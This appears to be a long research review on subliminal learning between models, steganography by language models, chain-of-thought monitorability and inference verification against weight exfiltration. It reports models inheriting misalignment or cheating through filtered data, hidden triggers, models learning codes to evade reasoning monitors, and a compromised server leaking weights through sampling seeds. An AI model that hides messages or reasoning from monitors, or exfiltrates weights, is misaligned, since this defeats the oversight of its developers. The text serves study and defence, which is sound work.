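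Irregular recommends technical controls that stop agents from making up passwords, with written instructions only as a supplement. A platform could generate the password itself and store it where the server can read it but the agent cannot. The agent then chooses none of the characters, so the monitor doesn't need a profile of the agent's habits for that password.

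## Number sequences that pass traits between models

A model's instructions can affect the numbers it writes, even when the instructions have nothing to do with numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a second model can pick up a trait from such numbers. They instructed one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those lists, the second model preferred owls much more often than before, although the lists never mentioned an animal.

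The experiment imitates distillation, a common way of building models in which developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They often filter the outputs first, so that the student learns the teacher's skills without its faults. Cloud and colleagues tested whether a trait can still pass from teacher to student despite the filtering.

### How the experiment works

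The researchers began with an ordinary model and gave a copy of it, the teacher, a trait. They usually did this with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every request. A cat prompt used in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." Cloud and colleagues told readers of a cross-post of their announcement that training the teacher to prefer an animal also works.

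The teacher then continued lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the request lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more numbers of at most three digits each. The reply begins 654, 823, 571. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Nief and colleagues kept 10,000 valid replies per dataset in their replication.

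Next, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, on the requests and replies. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's weights, the internal values that determine its behaviour. The student never saw the system prompt. To measure the trait, the researchers asked the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal and counted how often it named the teacher's animal.

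They compared the student with the original model and with a second student, trained on numbers its teacher wrote without the system prompt. The second comparison matters more because training on thousands of lists might change a model's answers regardless of the teacher's trait.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1, student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher.

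Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, which gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its sequences, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers. The same happened when they trained a student on the teacher's written reasoning about maths problems, keeping only correct and harmless-looking examples. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

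*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of its four authors with the original paper, later tested for misbehaviour in a chess environment where a model can beat its opponent only by tampering with the game. The teacher cheated in nearly every game. Three students trained on 100,000 of its number lists cheated in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating trait. Each student played only 64 games, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain much more information than the number lists alone.

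*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* version of the research, appeared in April 2026. The 2025 announcement already covered computer code and maths reasoning as well as numbers. In 2025 the researchers said that teacher and student must share a starting model, but in the *Nature* abstract they also include "behaviourally matched" models. They add that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from, as well as how models behave.

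### Why inspection found nothing

Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the filtered data by reading many examples themselves, asking language models to classify the data, and putting examples into a model's prompt to see whether the model would pick up the trait from reading them. None of these methods reliably revealed it.

A filter that searches for references to owls would find none in these lists. But the lists are not perfectly disguised in Cachin's sense, because the teacher's numbers must follow a slightly different distribution from the original model's for training on them to have any effect. A monitor who had the original model and knew the system prompt could compare each list's probability with and without the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues made a similar calculation for another teacher to select the half of its replies most characteristic of it. In practice, though,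 a monitor wouldn't know which of countless possible traits to test for.

It is unclear how much of the signal lies in the frequency of each number. In GPT-4.1 nano, Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling numbers across replies sharply reduced the effect, which suggests that order matters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with smaller models that had no instruction training. They replaced every number in the lists with an independent random draw from the teacher's number frequencies. These artificial lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of small research models, and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. For some models, a monitor with a reliable baseline might therefore detect something unusual by counting how often each number appears, but the counts wouldn't show what the trait is.

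Content checks work better on a related effect called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions in prose. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which people and language models could often identify the teacher's preference from the filtered answers. The preference had left faint traces in the meaning of the answers that the first filter missed.

### The shared starting point

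When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, the trait did not pass. It also didn't pass reliably between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, although the three divide text into the same tokens. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. Any capable student should have been able to learn a general connection between owls and certain numbers, so the numbers seem to contain patterns that pass on the trait only to models closely related to the teacher.

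A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how number sequences can pass a trait between models. Both weights start at zero. The model's score for owls is a + b, and its score for a certain number is a. Training a teacher to prefer owls raises both weights to 0.1, so its owl score becomes 0.2 and its number score rises to 0.1 as a side effect. A student with the same starting weights is trained only to match the teacher's number score. This raises a to 0.1, so the student's owl score also rises to 0.1, half of the teacher's. In a differently built student, the owl score might be b − a, and the same training would lower it.

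Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Let L be the error that the teacher's training reduced, such as its error in answering "owl". Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights a small distance ε in the direction u that reduces L fastest. On an unrelated input, the teacher's outputs then change by about εJu, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student with the same starting weights that tries to match these outputs moves in the direction εJᵀJu. (This version measures the mismatch by its square.) The overlap between the teacher's direction and the student's is

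u · εJᵀJu = ε‖Ju‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so for any input, a sufficiently small step by the student cannot increase L. The step reduces L unless Ju is zero, which means that the teacher's training had no effect on its outputs for that input.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions: the teacher and student have the same starting weights, the teacher is only one small training step away from them, and the student learns from the teacher's full output scores, with no filtering. The experiments with language models used many training steps and filtered the data, and most of them trained the student on the numbers the teacher wrote rather than on its output scores. The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the effect, which could be negligible. A co-author admitted in the online discussion that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict their results.

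### Learning digits from noise

The same effect appears in a much simpler network. Cloud and colleagues used a classifier for handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student, which had the same initial weights as the teacher, only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could recognise digits afterwards, even though its training included no digit images or labels.

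Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs. The students classified 55% of digits correctly on average, with individual results ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%. All the outputs depend on the same earlier layers of the network, so matching three of them also makes those layers more like the teacher's.

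Kitkana and Arora also tested whether the theorem's explanation still holds over many steps. At each step, they compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two directions agreed slightly on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). When they removed this shared component, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, but it still matched the extra outputs just as well. This is good evidence that a weak but persistent alignment causes the effect in the digit network, though language models may work differently.

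*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extended the mathematics to explain two other features of the demonstration. The number of extra outputs limits how much can pass between models, and random noise works better than real images because it activates more of the network.

### Transfer between different models

Later work has weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a starting model. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students from small models whose initial weights, training data and design they could vary separately. They counted a student as a success if it was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

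| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

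Even the lowest success rates are well above chance, so transfer does not strictly require a shared starting point, though sharing one makes it much stronger. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often appeared only after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability.

Results for larger models are mixed. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different starting models. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained an Nvidia Nemotron model on the Qwen model's answers to unrelated questions. The Nemotron model scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for a control, although it reached 80.9% when they taught it the task directly.

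Transfer between models is easier if the student can see the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But the teacher's probabilities cover animal names too, and filtering the text doesn't remove them. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training signal, and almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Much of this transfer therefore isn't subliminal in the original sense.

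### What the student learns

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt about cats acts much like such a vector, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Their account also predicts when a trait will not pass. In one model, vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change which animal the model named as its favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

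Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers depends on meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If the effect depended on such associations, adding random noise to the weights should blur them and weaken it. Instead, when teacher and student had the same noise, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. This suggests that accidental connections inside the model carry much of the signal, although Hadley and Gultepe accept that these connections may not carry all of it.

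Nief and colleagues argued that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for add-ons of every size. When they tuned the rate separately for each size, the smallest add-ons produced the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the trait strongly.

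LoRA therefore does not cause the effect, but Nief and colleagues were right that the effect depends heavily on the set-up. This is a further problem for content checks, because the same file of numbers can be harmless to one student model and change the behaviour of another.

The effect can also depend on the system prompt used in testing. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. Direct questions can fail to reveal a trait, however. Many of the students that Feng and colleagues tested answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but still brought up the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

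### A tendency instead of a message

Subliminal learning resembles a covert channel because information passes through data that looks unrelated to it. Unlike in the prisoners' problem, no sender plans to hide a message. The researchers only told the teacher to love owls, and the trait passed as a side effect. Nief and colleagues warn, however, that attackers might use the effect to poison training data.

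The recipient also has to train on the data. Cloud and colleagues found no effect when a model only read the numbers in its prompt. An agent that receives another agent's identifiers or random samples during a job should therefore not pick up a trait from them. The trait could pass later if a developer trains a model on the agents' logs.

The sequences pass on a tendency, which is far less information than the data could hold. Ten thousand lists of ten numbers, each from 0 to 999, could carry up to about a million bits, while picking one animal out of 64 takes six bits. Cloud and colleagues could not transmit a tendency to seek wealth, and they noticed that the student of a teacher model that likes owls might also come to like other birds. They doubted that a password of arbitrary length could be transmitted this way.

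Dubiński and colleagues showed that more than simple preferences can pass between models. They trained a teacher model to perform an arbitrary calculation that turns four numbers into four others, then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to unrelated questions. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct results, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best simple linear formula. A steering vector fitted directly to the task did equally well on familiar inputs but much worse on new ones, so Blank and colleagues' account may not cover such skills.

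In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts. A rule like this could be dangerous because a safety test without the trigger would miss it.

Both results relied on the teacher's probabilities. When the student was trained only on the teacher's text, it learned the format of the calculation's answers but not the calculation. The French rule passed through the numbers alone, but this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17%. A monitor can reduce the risk considerably by keeping the teacher's probabilities out of the training data.

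### Countermeasures

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead of the data. Its method, liminal training, penalises the student for moving away from the original model's next-token probabilities. The penalty is strongest at the start and fades to zero. Across five models trained on number lists, it cut the average rise in the probability of the teacher's animal from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points. That result alone proves little, since the penalty may have kept the student from learning the lists.

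The test with maths reasoning is more informative because the student had something useful to learn. The animal's probability rose by 0.9 points instead of 3.3, while the average improvement on a maths test hardly changed, from 23.0 to 22.2 points. One of the five models, Llama 3 8B, improved by about seven points less. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some layers of the network worked less consistently.

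Feng and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that several standard ways of restraining a student's training made the trait pass more strongly. But most of their restraints limit changes to the weights, not to the output probabilities, and they chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. Nobody has yet settled which restraints help, or when. In the digit demonstration, Kitkana and Arora found that liminal training only reduced accuracy from 55% to 49%.

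*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a developer to identify the hidden trait without first guessing what it is. The same teacher produces data for several tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the original model on each task's data. The copies learn different skills, but the trait should change all of them in much the same way. The method estimates this common change. Exaggerating it makes a model bring up the trait in unrelated answers, where a person can recognise it, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

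In tests with animal preferences, the method found the traits and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. But it always produces some common change, even if there is no trait, so a person has to judge the result. Liminal training, an earlier defence, doesn't require knowing the trait, though it doesn't reveal it either. Egan and colleagues overlook this when they say that all earlier defences require knowing the trait.

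A developer who knows which model wrote the data can choose a student model from an unrelated family before training starts. In most tests so far, this has made trait transfer weak or undetectable.

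## Tests of whether models can hide messages on purpose

In subliminal learning, a trait passes between models without any model trying to send it. Researchers have also tested deliberate hiding, usually by telling a model to conceal a message and checking whether another model can read it. These tests measure whether a model can hide a message when told to. They don't show whether it would do so without being told, or whether a model that can hide messages in prose or pictures could also hide them in identifiers, seeds and other random-looking data.

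### Hiding a message on request

Roger and Greenblatt in 2023, and Mathew and colleagues in 2024, showed that language models could learn a scheme for hiding messages through training, but the models they used are now several generations old. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Usman Anwar and colleagues, cites *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, published by Zolkowski and colleagues in 2025, as evidence that leading models had only basic steganographic abilities at the time. These models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the writing became more complex.

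Copies of one model might be better at reading each other's messages than different models are, because they have the same weights and might think of the same method without agreeing on it beforehand. Researchers tested this on models from early 2025. They gave one model a short message and a list of numbers to use as a secret key, and let it choose how to encode the message. A second model received the same key and had to work out the method. OpenAI's o3-mini was especially good at encoding, but models from DeepSeek and Google read its messages as well as another copy of o3-mini did.

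Copies of the same model had a larger advantage when the models had to think of a key themselves. GPT-4.1 could read half of the messages it had encoded correctly, and other models had less success. A version of GPT-4.1 with further training on a narrow subject wrote messages that no other model in the test could read. The training seems to have mattered more than the shared weights.

The researchers also asked o3-mini to hide a message in innocent-looking text, while another model acted as the overseer and flagged anything suspicious. o3-mini always tried, but it couldn't run code and often made mistakes when it encrypted the message in text. It also often ignored the key, so a reader without the key could decode the message just as easily. Agents can usually run code, so they might make fewer encryption mistakes.

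More recently, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger model. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, they asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages, each in its own picture. A fresh copy of the model then looked at a screenshot of each picture and had to say whether it contained a message and, if so, what the message was. The copy did not see the code that drew the picture, and the two had not agreed on a method.

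The model used five families of methods across the 50 pictures. Kezin and colleagues show one picture from each family, and the copy read four of the five. These are chosen examples, so they don't give a success rate for all 50. The model used the same method in 33 of the 50 pictures, and Claude's passwords showed a similar pattern. This repetition helps a copy guess the method, but it helps a monitor just as much, because a monitor that checks for this method first will be right about two-thirds of the time.

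Developers can also train a model to hide messages. *StegoBench* (2026) tested which of 18 known schemes for hiding messages in text a model can learn from examples. Training worked when the model could encode the message through local choices, token by token. Schemes that require planning across a whole text are presumably harder to learn.

### Hiding without an instruction

A model may be able to hide messages but have no tendency to do so. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025) tests for both the ability and the tendency. In some experiments, the researchers tell models to hide messages. In others, they put models in realistic situations that give them an incentive to hide their reasoning, without telling them to, and look for both the intention to hide it and the skill to do so.

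Most other evidence about unprompted hiding comes from training that accidentally rewards it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a developer might penalise a model whenever this reasoning mentions something undesirable. *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) found that models penalised for using certain strings learned to write others in their place, though nobody had told them to hide anything. The models also replaced strings they had not seen in training.

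This result was hard to achieve. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, which describes part of the same work, used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The attempts generally stalled because the model never found a useful code, or because it learned to fool the monitor instead. A larger model might find codes more easily, so the difficulty is only weakly reassuring.

Odd language in a model's reasoning is ambiguous evidence that it is hiding a message. Anwar and colleagues quote a passage in which OpenAI's o3 used strange words, and consider it unclear whether the model was trying to encode something. Some evaluations ask another model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. This check can flag strange text that training produced for harmless reasons, and it can miss a well-hidden message that looks normal.

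According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning by April 2026. The test is described in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the developer's report on the new model. It checks for codes the model may have picked up during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. The testers collect reasoning that led to correct answers and have another model reword it. They then train one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the reworded version. If the original contained a code that helped the model solve problems, rewording should have destroyed it, and the second copy should do worse on new problems than the first.

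Either result is hard to interpret. If the two copies perform equally well, there may have been no code, the rewording may have left it intact, or the base model may never have learned to use it. In Anwar and colleagues' tests, a rewording prompt adapted from the Anthropic method failed to remove five of six codes. If the second copy does worse, the rewording may have dropped a necessary step of ordinary reasoning. Roger, who proposed the method in 2025, acknowledged that both rewording and retraining make the results harder to interpret.

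### Usable information

Anwar and colleagues propose that an auditor test for hidden messages by giving the same text to two models. One of them, the Receiver, may know how to decode it. The other, the Sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt a task with known answers, once with the text and once without it. If the text helps the Receiver much more than the Sentinel, it probably contains something that the Sentinel can't read.

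The auditor measures usable information, which is how much a text helps a particular kind of reader. A note in French may contain the answer to a question but have no usable information for someone who reads only English. Classical information theory does not account for this difference. Encrypting a text need not reduce its information in the classical sense, even though a reader without the key cannot use it.

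Let X be the task, Z the text and V a group of readers. U_V(X) is the best average score that any reader in the group can achieve from the task alone, and U_V(X, Z) is the best average score with the text as well. The usable information is the difference:

I_V = U_V(X, Z) − U_V(X)

The steganographic gap is the Receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

The normalised gap is Δ divided by I_receiver, and is at most 1. It is the share of the Receiver's usable information that the Sentinel cannot get, when the text helps the Receiver and the gap is positive.

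For example, an operator might suspect that each progress note one agent sends to another contains a hidden instruction about which of four customer files to copy. An auditor could collect many notes and ask both models to name the file for each one. Without the notes, the models could only guess.

| | Receiver | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the notes | 25% | 25% |
| Accuracy with the notes | 85% | 40% |
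| Usable information | 60 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The gap is 45 percentage points and the normalised gap is 45/60, or 0.75. The Sentinel therefore cannot extract three-quarters of what the second agent can learn from the notes. If the notes had named the file in plain English, both models would have gained 60 points and the gap would have been zero.

The calculation uses only four accuracy figures, none of which depends on what innocent notes look like. Cachin's measure requires the cover distribution, meaning the distribution of innocent samples. Nobody can estimate that distribution for a model's reasoning without first knowing which samples are innocent, which is what the test is supposed to find out. The calculation therefore uses the Sentinel as its point of comparison instead of innocent samples.

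The gap also depends on how useful the hidden information is, not on how much there is. One hidden bit could produce a large gap if the second agent learns from it whether anybody is watching, while thousands of bits irrelevant to the task would produce none.

In principle, this test also works on data that looks random, since an encrypted message in an identifier would help a Receiver with the key but not a Sentinel without it. However, the auditor needs access to the Receiver, so the test can't be used when the identifiers go to a person outside the company.

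### How the measure performed

Anwar and colleagues mostly tested the measure on codes they supplied, because the models available to them were poor at hiding messages. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning for school maths problems, exam questions and a puzzle about a series of coin flips. The Receiver saw the original reasoning, while the Sentinel saw a version with some words in a simple cipher. When the same model played both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were.

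A weaker Sentinel produced negative gaps when only a few words were in cipher. The readable reasoning helped it more than it helped the Receiver, because the Sentinel had more to learn. The two readers therefore need similar ability, or the gap partly measures their difference in ability.

Next, the researchers trained three versions of a model on the coin puzzle, one with a large set of code words, one with a small set and one with none. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the large-code model was the Receiver and the model without a code was the Sentinel. With the small-code model as Sentinel instead, the gap fell to 0.29, and the reasoning raised the Receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 37.

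An auditor could not have predicted these gaps by counting unfamiliar words. The gap was 0.70 with the small-code model as Receiver and the model without a code as Sentinel, and 0.29 in the earlier pairing, although the Sentinel faced two unknown code words in both. Giving the Sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap, because it worked out the code words more often.

In the most realistic test of a supplied code, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in cipher. The model's task was to write a program with a backdoor that a secret input activates. The auditor asked each reader to find the secret input in the reasoning. The gap grew with the number of training examples. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 did better than those based on the newer, more capable GPT-5, perhaps because they had more in common with the Receiver, or because GPT-5 has stricter guardrails.

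The size of the gap also depends on what the auditor asks. In another experiment, the cipher changed words but left numbers readable. There was almost no gap when the auditor asked for the answer to a maths problem, but a large one when the auditor asked whether the same reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. An auditor who asked only about the maths would miss the large gap completely. Anwar and colleagues suggest asking a set of questions, each based on a specific threat. This is sensible, but it covers only the threats somebody has thought of.

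One experiment let a model find its own way to pass on information. The model was trained with reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from the summary alone. In the training data, the correct decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality, but the model lost reward for mentioning it. The applicants' finances alone predicted the correct decision about 70% of the time. The trained model was correct about 90% of the time, so its summaries must have conveyed more than the finances.

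The original, untrained model could read the decision from these summaries as accurately as the trained model, at 88%. The trained model had no advantage, so the summaries do not count as steganographic by this measure, even though they conveyed the decision indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues, who designed this set-up in 2025, trained their model for much longer. It first used a signal that any model could read, then switched to a private one that gave it an advantage over the original model. This is some of the better evidence that a model can develop a private code without being told to, although the training rewarded it for doing so.

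The formula uses the best score each group of readers could achieve, but an auditor sees only the scores that a particular prompt produces. In the customer files example, if a better prompt raised the Sentinel's accuracy from 40% to 70%, the gap would shrink from 45 points to 15. Two-thirds of the apparent hiding would then have been the result of prompting the Sentinel badly. An underperforming Receiver makes the measured gap too small, and a Receiver that recognises the test might underperform on purpose.

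Anwar and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder here than in ordinary tests, because a Receiver has to match the Sentinel's score without information about which Sentinel the auditor uses. This is plausible, but they leave robustness against a determined Receiver to future work. A positive gap also doesn't prove intent, since a more capable reader may understand a difficult text better. Comparing several Sentinels helps, because a gap that persists even with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

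*Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and three co-authors, 4 December 2026) aims to establish whether a given model can reason in hidden form at all. It looks for signs of this ability in transfer effects, which are changes in how well a model does one task after training on another. A developer who knew that a model lacked the ability could rely more on reading its reasoning. Evidence that a model has the ability would not show that the model uses it.

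### Control over written reasoning

Developers typically monitor an AI agent by having another model read its actions and the reasoning in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This works less well if models can control what they write in their reasoning, so OpenAI and AISI have both measured how much control models have.

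In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test called CoT-Control and reported that leading models have little control over their reasoning. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning will have trouble keeping a plan out of it.

By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported a worse outlook. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can each increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can follow a model, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

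AISI's results are similar. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used tests of models before release to track the properties that make monitoring possible. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The finding covers only models given explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often this happens in normal use.

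This is indirect evidence about hidden messages, because leaving a subject out of a text is easier than encoding a message in it, and an agent usually doesn't send its reasoning to the outside world. Control over reasoning still matters because an agent may need to plan before it hides something. A monitor who reads that plan can catch the agent even if the identifier carrying the message is statistically indistinguishable from random. Monitors can rely on this less as models gain more control over their reasoning.

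### From prose to random-looking data

None of these evaluations tested whether a model could hide a message in an identifier, a seed or a compressed file. The shared-key test came closest, because o3-mini did not have to make its encoded message look like ordinary text. But the researchers checked only whether other models could decode the messages, not whether anyone could tell them apart from random strings.

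Tests on prose probably underestimate what an agent could do with random-looking data. To hide a message in prose, a model has to encode it correctly and also keep the text natural. In a uniformly random field, a properly encrypted message already looks like the expected data, so the model only has to encrypt it correctly. o3-mini often failed to do this without code, but standard software does it reliably. A model's poor results on prose are therefore weak evidence that an agent able to run commands couldn't hide messages in random-looking data. If the agent did use software to encrypt a message, a complete log of its commands would include that step.

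## Re-running a model with its recorded seed

An operator can't use a log of an agent's commands to explain a value that the language model wrote itself, but can check the value by re-running the model. The model's output depends on its weights, its input and the random numbers that the sampler uses to pick each token. The sampler derives these numbers from a sampling seed, so an operator who has recorded the seed can repeat the calculation and check whether the model writes the same text. Researchers call this inference verification, where inference means running a trained model.

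### From a seed to a token

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose an agent has written "The sample is" and only three tokens can follow:

| Next token | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|
| ready | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| complete | 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| attached | 0.20 | 0.80 to 1 |

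The sampler uses the seed and the position in the text to calculate a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.62, the next token is "complete". Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same seed gets 0.62 again, and therefore the same token.

This method is the inverse probability transform. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, instead uses the Gumbel-Max trick. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the seed yields 0.10 for "ready", 1.05 for "complete" and 0.40 for "attached", the totals are −0.59, −0.15 and −1.21, so vLLM picks "complete" by a margin of 0.44. Over many seeds, both methods pick each token in proportion to its probability.

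### Why a replay can differ

A replay doesn't always produce exactly the same probabilities, because computers round as they add, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. For example, if a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces, and the split depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. The batch size varies with how busy the server is.

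These differences rarely change the chosen token, because they matter only if the random number falls very close to a boundary. If the number is 0.7999 and another GPU puts the boundary at 0.7998 instead of 0.8, the replay selects "attached" instead of "complete".

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. At about 95% of points, all responses with the same text up to that point continued with the same token. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, the share was 99.8%, so most of the variation probably comes from busy, shared servers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 98% of tokens typically match on replay, and that the rest usually have only two or three plausible alternatives.

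### A server that leaks its own model

Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over the server running a valuable model and wants to send the model's weights to an accomplice outside. The operator can block or limit most routes out of the data centre, but the server has to send responses to users. The server could hide data in those responses by changing which tokens are chosen. Here the sender is the server, not the model, but the same check covers anything the model writes, including a filename or a password.

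The researchers describe the attack as a game in which a string of n random bits represents the weights. The attacker's program on the server sees the bits and composes a response, which a warden either flags or lets through. The attacker wins if the response gets through and the accomplice recovers all n bits. A blind guess would recover them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The warden's policy is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest responses with probability at most α and no attacker wins with probability more than 2⁻ⁿ + ε. The accomplice knows the seed in one version of the game but not in the other.

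In practice, the warden is a separate verification server. The system that receives users' requests keeps a log of each request, the response, the model version and the seed. The verification server then re-runs a random sample of the logged requests on a trusted copy of the model. It feeds the model each request together with the logged response and calculates the probabilities at every position in one pass, which typically processes tokens three to ten times as fast as generating them. It doesn't generate a new response, because a single different token would change everything after it.

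A small sample is enough to find a large leak. If 1% of all messages contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one that does, however many messages the server sends.

### Who sets the seed

The scheme relies on several trust assumptions:

- The verification server runs the correct code and does not itself leak the weights.
- A log that nobody can alter unnoticed records every request, response and seed.
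- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which requests the verifier will check.
- Every outgoing response belongs to an incoming request.
- Nothing leaks through side channels such as timing.
- A trusted generator supplies the random numbers for sampling.

The paper is inconsistent about whether attackers can control the seed. Its threat model lets outside attackers set the seed in their requests, but its appendix on trust assumptions says that no attacker may choose or influence it. The appendix's rule is safer, and one of the paper's recommended defences is not letting users set seeds.

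The worst arrangement would be to let the compromised server pick the seed. It could try 1,000 seeds and send the response that best encoded its hidden message. The replay would match, but the choice of seed could carry up to 10 bits, much as a signer's free choice of nonce can. If an outsider sets the seed, the server loses this choice, but the accomplice then knows the seed, and the paper's tighter bounds assume that the accomplice doesn't know it. A trusted component outside the server should therefore draw the seed, log it before the model starts and limit the number of retries.

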